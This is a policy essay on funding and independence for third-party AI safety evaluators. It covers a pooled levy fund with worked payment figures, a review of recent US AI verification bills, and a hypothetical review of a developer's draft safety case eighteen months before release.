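### Who should pay the reviewers

AI companies now largely choose who evaluates them, and many pay for the evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. As a result, many risky mortgage securities received top ratings.

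One proposal is a compulsory pooled fund. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the companies' money and choose the evaluator for each review. Companies could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would compete by submitting test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. The administrator would pay evaluators for completed stages of work, whatever they found.

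The precedents support parts of this design:

- The US board that oversees company auditors gets its money from a legally required fee, under a budget that the securities regulator approves. But companies still hire their own auditors, so the board is a precedent for collecting money and not for assigning reviewers.
- Britain's financial regulator can order an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert.
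- Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions. The trust holds the members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the money.

The Gujarat trial is closer to the full proposal, but it assigned auditors at random, which leaves less room for favouritism than a competition does. An AI fund could combine the two methods by drawing lots among qualified bidders. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body check a random selection of completed reviews, in place of Gujarat's re-checks.

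They also cite the FDA's user fees as a model for making companies pay. But an AI fund that copied the fees' renewal every five years would give developers the same collective bargaining power that drug companies have.

How the fund charges developers also matters. Suppose it needs $100 million a year from three developers with revenues of $50 billion, $5 billion and $0.1 billion. The table shows what each would pay, in millions of dollars.

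| Developer's revenue | Levy by revenue | Equal shares | By revenue, with no firm paying over half | By revenue, after the largest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 90.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | 9.1 | 33.3 | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| $0.1 billion | 0.2 | 33.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A proportional levy costs each developer about 0.18% of its revenue. Equal shares would take a third of the smallest developer's revenue, so the proportional levy does well at limiting the advantage of incumbents. But more than 90% of the money comes from one company. If payment were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave. Without it, the fund would have to shrink to $9.3 million or charge the others nearly 11 times as much.

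Capping the largest payer's share would reduce the dependence, but the two smaller developers would then pay about 1% of their revenue and the largest only 0.1%. Setting the levy formula in law, with penalties for not paying, would be better. Kalkar and colleagues also want payment in advance and enough money in reserve. A reserve of one year's budget would let reviews continue while the largest payer fought the levy in court.

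Even a levy fixed in law would be open to political pressure, because the largest payer could lobby to change the law. A formula based only on revenue would also charge a company with one simple model as much as a rival with the same revenue and ten risky models. Kalkar and colleagues would take the expected work into account and apply a sliding scale, which is fairer but gives companies more to dispute.

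### What current laws and bills require

US lawmakers have begun to create a role for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues reviewed the laws and bills as of October 2026, including these four.

| Law or bill | Status | Required reviews | Who approves the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None | Government Operations Agency |
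| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No agency specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | None; a voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Every six months for very large frontier developers | Commerce Department |

California's law sets standards for reviewers but does not require developers to use reviewers who meet them. Organisations can earn the state's approval by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. This could help a developer find a competent reviewer, but the developer can still choose a friendly one or none.

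Illinois requires the audits, and its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. But the law requires each developer to "annually retain a third party", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. A developer that hires its own auditor can also replace it, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Yearly audits are also infrequent for a company that releases a model every two months, which could release six models between audits.

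Companies that volunteer for review in Connecticut and pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This encourages companies to volunteer, but it also increases the temptation to look for a lenient reviewer. The state sets the risk standards, which limits how far a reviewer can lower them.

The FRONTIER AI Act would require the most frequent reviews and have the federal government license the reviewers. The Commerce Department, which would issue the licences, used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. A reviewer that depends on the department for its licence might be too harsh on a company that the administration dislikes. Mehta suggests protections against abuse by a government body that collects safety reports, such as legal limits on how it uses the information, court review and an expiry date that makes legislators reconsider its powers. An expiry date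 makes sense for these powers, but putting one on the levy would bring back the drug industry's bargaining rounds.

Kalkar and colleagues mention no pooled fund in any of these measures, and their summary includes no rules on rotation or public logs of early meetings. Agencies may be able to add some of these safeguards through regulations or licence conditions. For example, Illinois could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them by lot, if its law allows.

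What should happen after a bad review is also unsettled. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill in which Anthropic suggests that the government should act only when an evaluation finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. With that threshold, most unfavourable findings would have no legal effect, and reviewers would have to rely on publicity.

### A draft safety case 18 months before release

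An imaginary developer with $5 billion in revenue plans to release a model in 18 months and brings its draft safety case to the government. The model doesn't exist yet, and the developer will probably release several others first. Reviewers therefore can't judge whether the new model is safe, but they can discuss what evidence would show that it is. In this example, a law has created the fund and an oversight body, but nobody can block the release.

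| Months before release | Who does the work | What they record | What they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 6 | Three advisers from the oversight body meet the developer | Every contact, each draft and all written advice | Which claims need evidence, and which tests would count |
| 6 to 3 | Advisers leave; a four-person panel starts work inside the company | A handover note and a test plan | Whether the developer's tests are sound |
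| 3 to 0 | The panel tests the model; two experts from another organisation run their own checks | Separate conclusions, then a joint discussion | Whether the evidence supports the safety case |

The fund draws the panel's organisation by lot from the qualified bidders. No panel member has advised this developer on the safety case, and the next model will get a different panel. Members read the advisers' log but can call the advisers only to ask questions of fact, with a written record of each call. The panel does not advise the developer on how to fix the flaws it finds. If the developer wants help, it returns to the advisers.

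The second team has its own access to the model and chooses its own tests. The agreement includes this access from the start, so the developer cannot refuse it later, but the team does not get involved until the last three months. The delay keeps its members' perspective fresh, but it also means they may find a serious flaw late.

If the model turns out to be more capable than the safety case assumed, or the developer gives it new tools, the early agreement on tests lapses and the panel decides what else it needs. The developer must report such changes within a week. The panel can also check saved versions of the model for them.

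The panel publishes one of three findings: the evidence supports the safety case, it does not, or there is too little evidence to tell. Without the third option, a developer could benefit from withholding information. The panel includes the second team's conclusion even if that conclusion differs. The developer then decides whether to release the model, and its board must answer any serious objection in writing. If the objection remains unresolved, the panel takes it to a government agency. If lawmakers later allow an agency to block releases, the agency should keep that power, so that the panel only has to report what it found.

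If the advisers work half-time for a year, the panel full-time for six months and the second team full-time for three months, the review takes four person-years. At $500,000 per person-year, including computing, it costs $2 million, or 2% of the $100 million fund. The developer's levy is $9.1 million whatever the panel finds. A start-up with a similar model would get the same review for a levy of $0.2 million.

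The oversight body should watch for these signs that independence is failing:

- Objections in the log disappear from the final report without a written answer.
- Senior officials meet the developer without adding the meeting to the log.
- The developer reduces access after an unfavourable finding, or mostly challenges the evaluators known to be strict.
- Evaluators who wrote favourable reports get jobs at the developer more often than their colleagues do.
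- Small developers wait longer for advice than large ones.
- The panel and the second team almost never disagree with the advisers.

The last sign is only reliable over many decisions. Suppose unbiased reviewers would agree with the advisers 80% of the time. By chance, they would agree five times in a row about a third of the time, but 15 times in a row less than 4% of the time.

Testing panels on mock safety cases with planted flaws could give an earlier warning that they rely too heavily on the early advice, because such panels would miss more flaws in the parts the advisers had endorsed.
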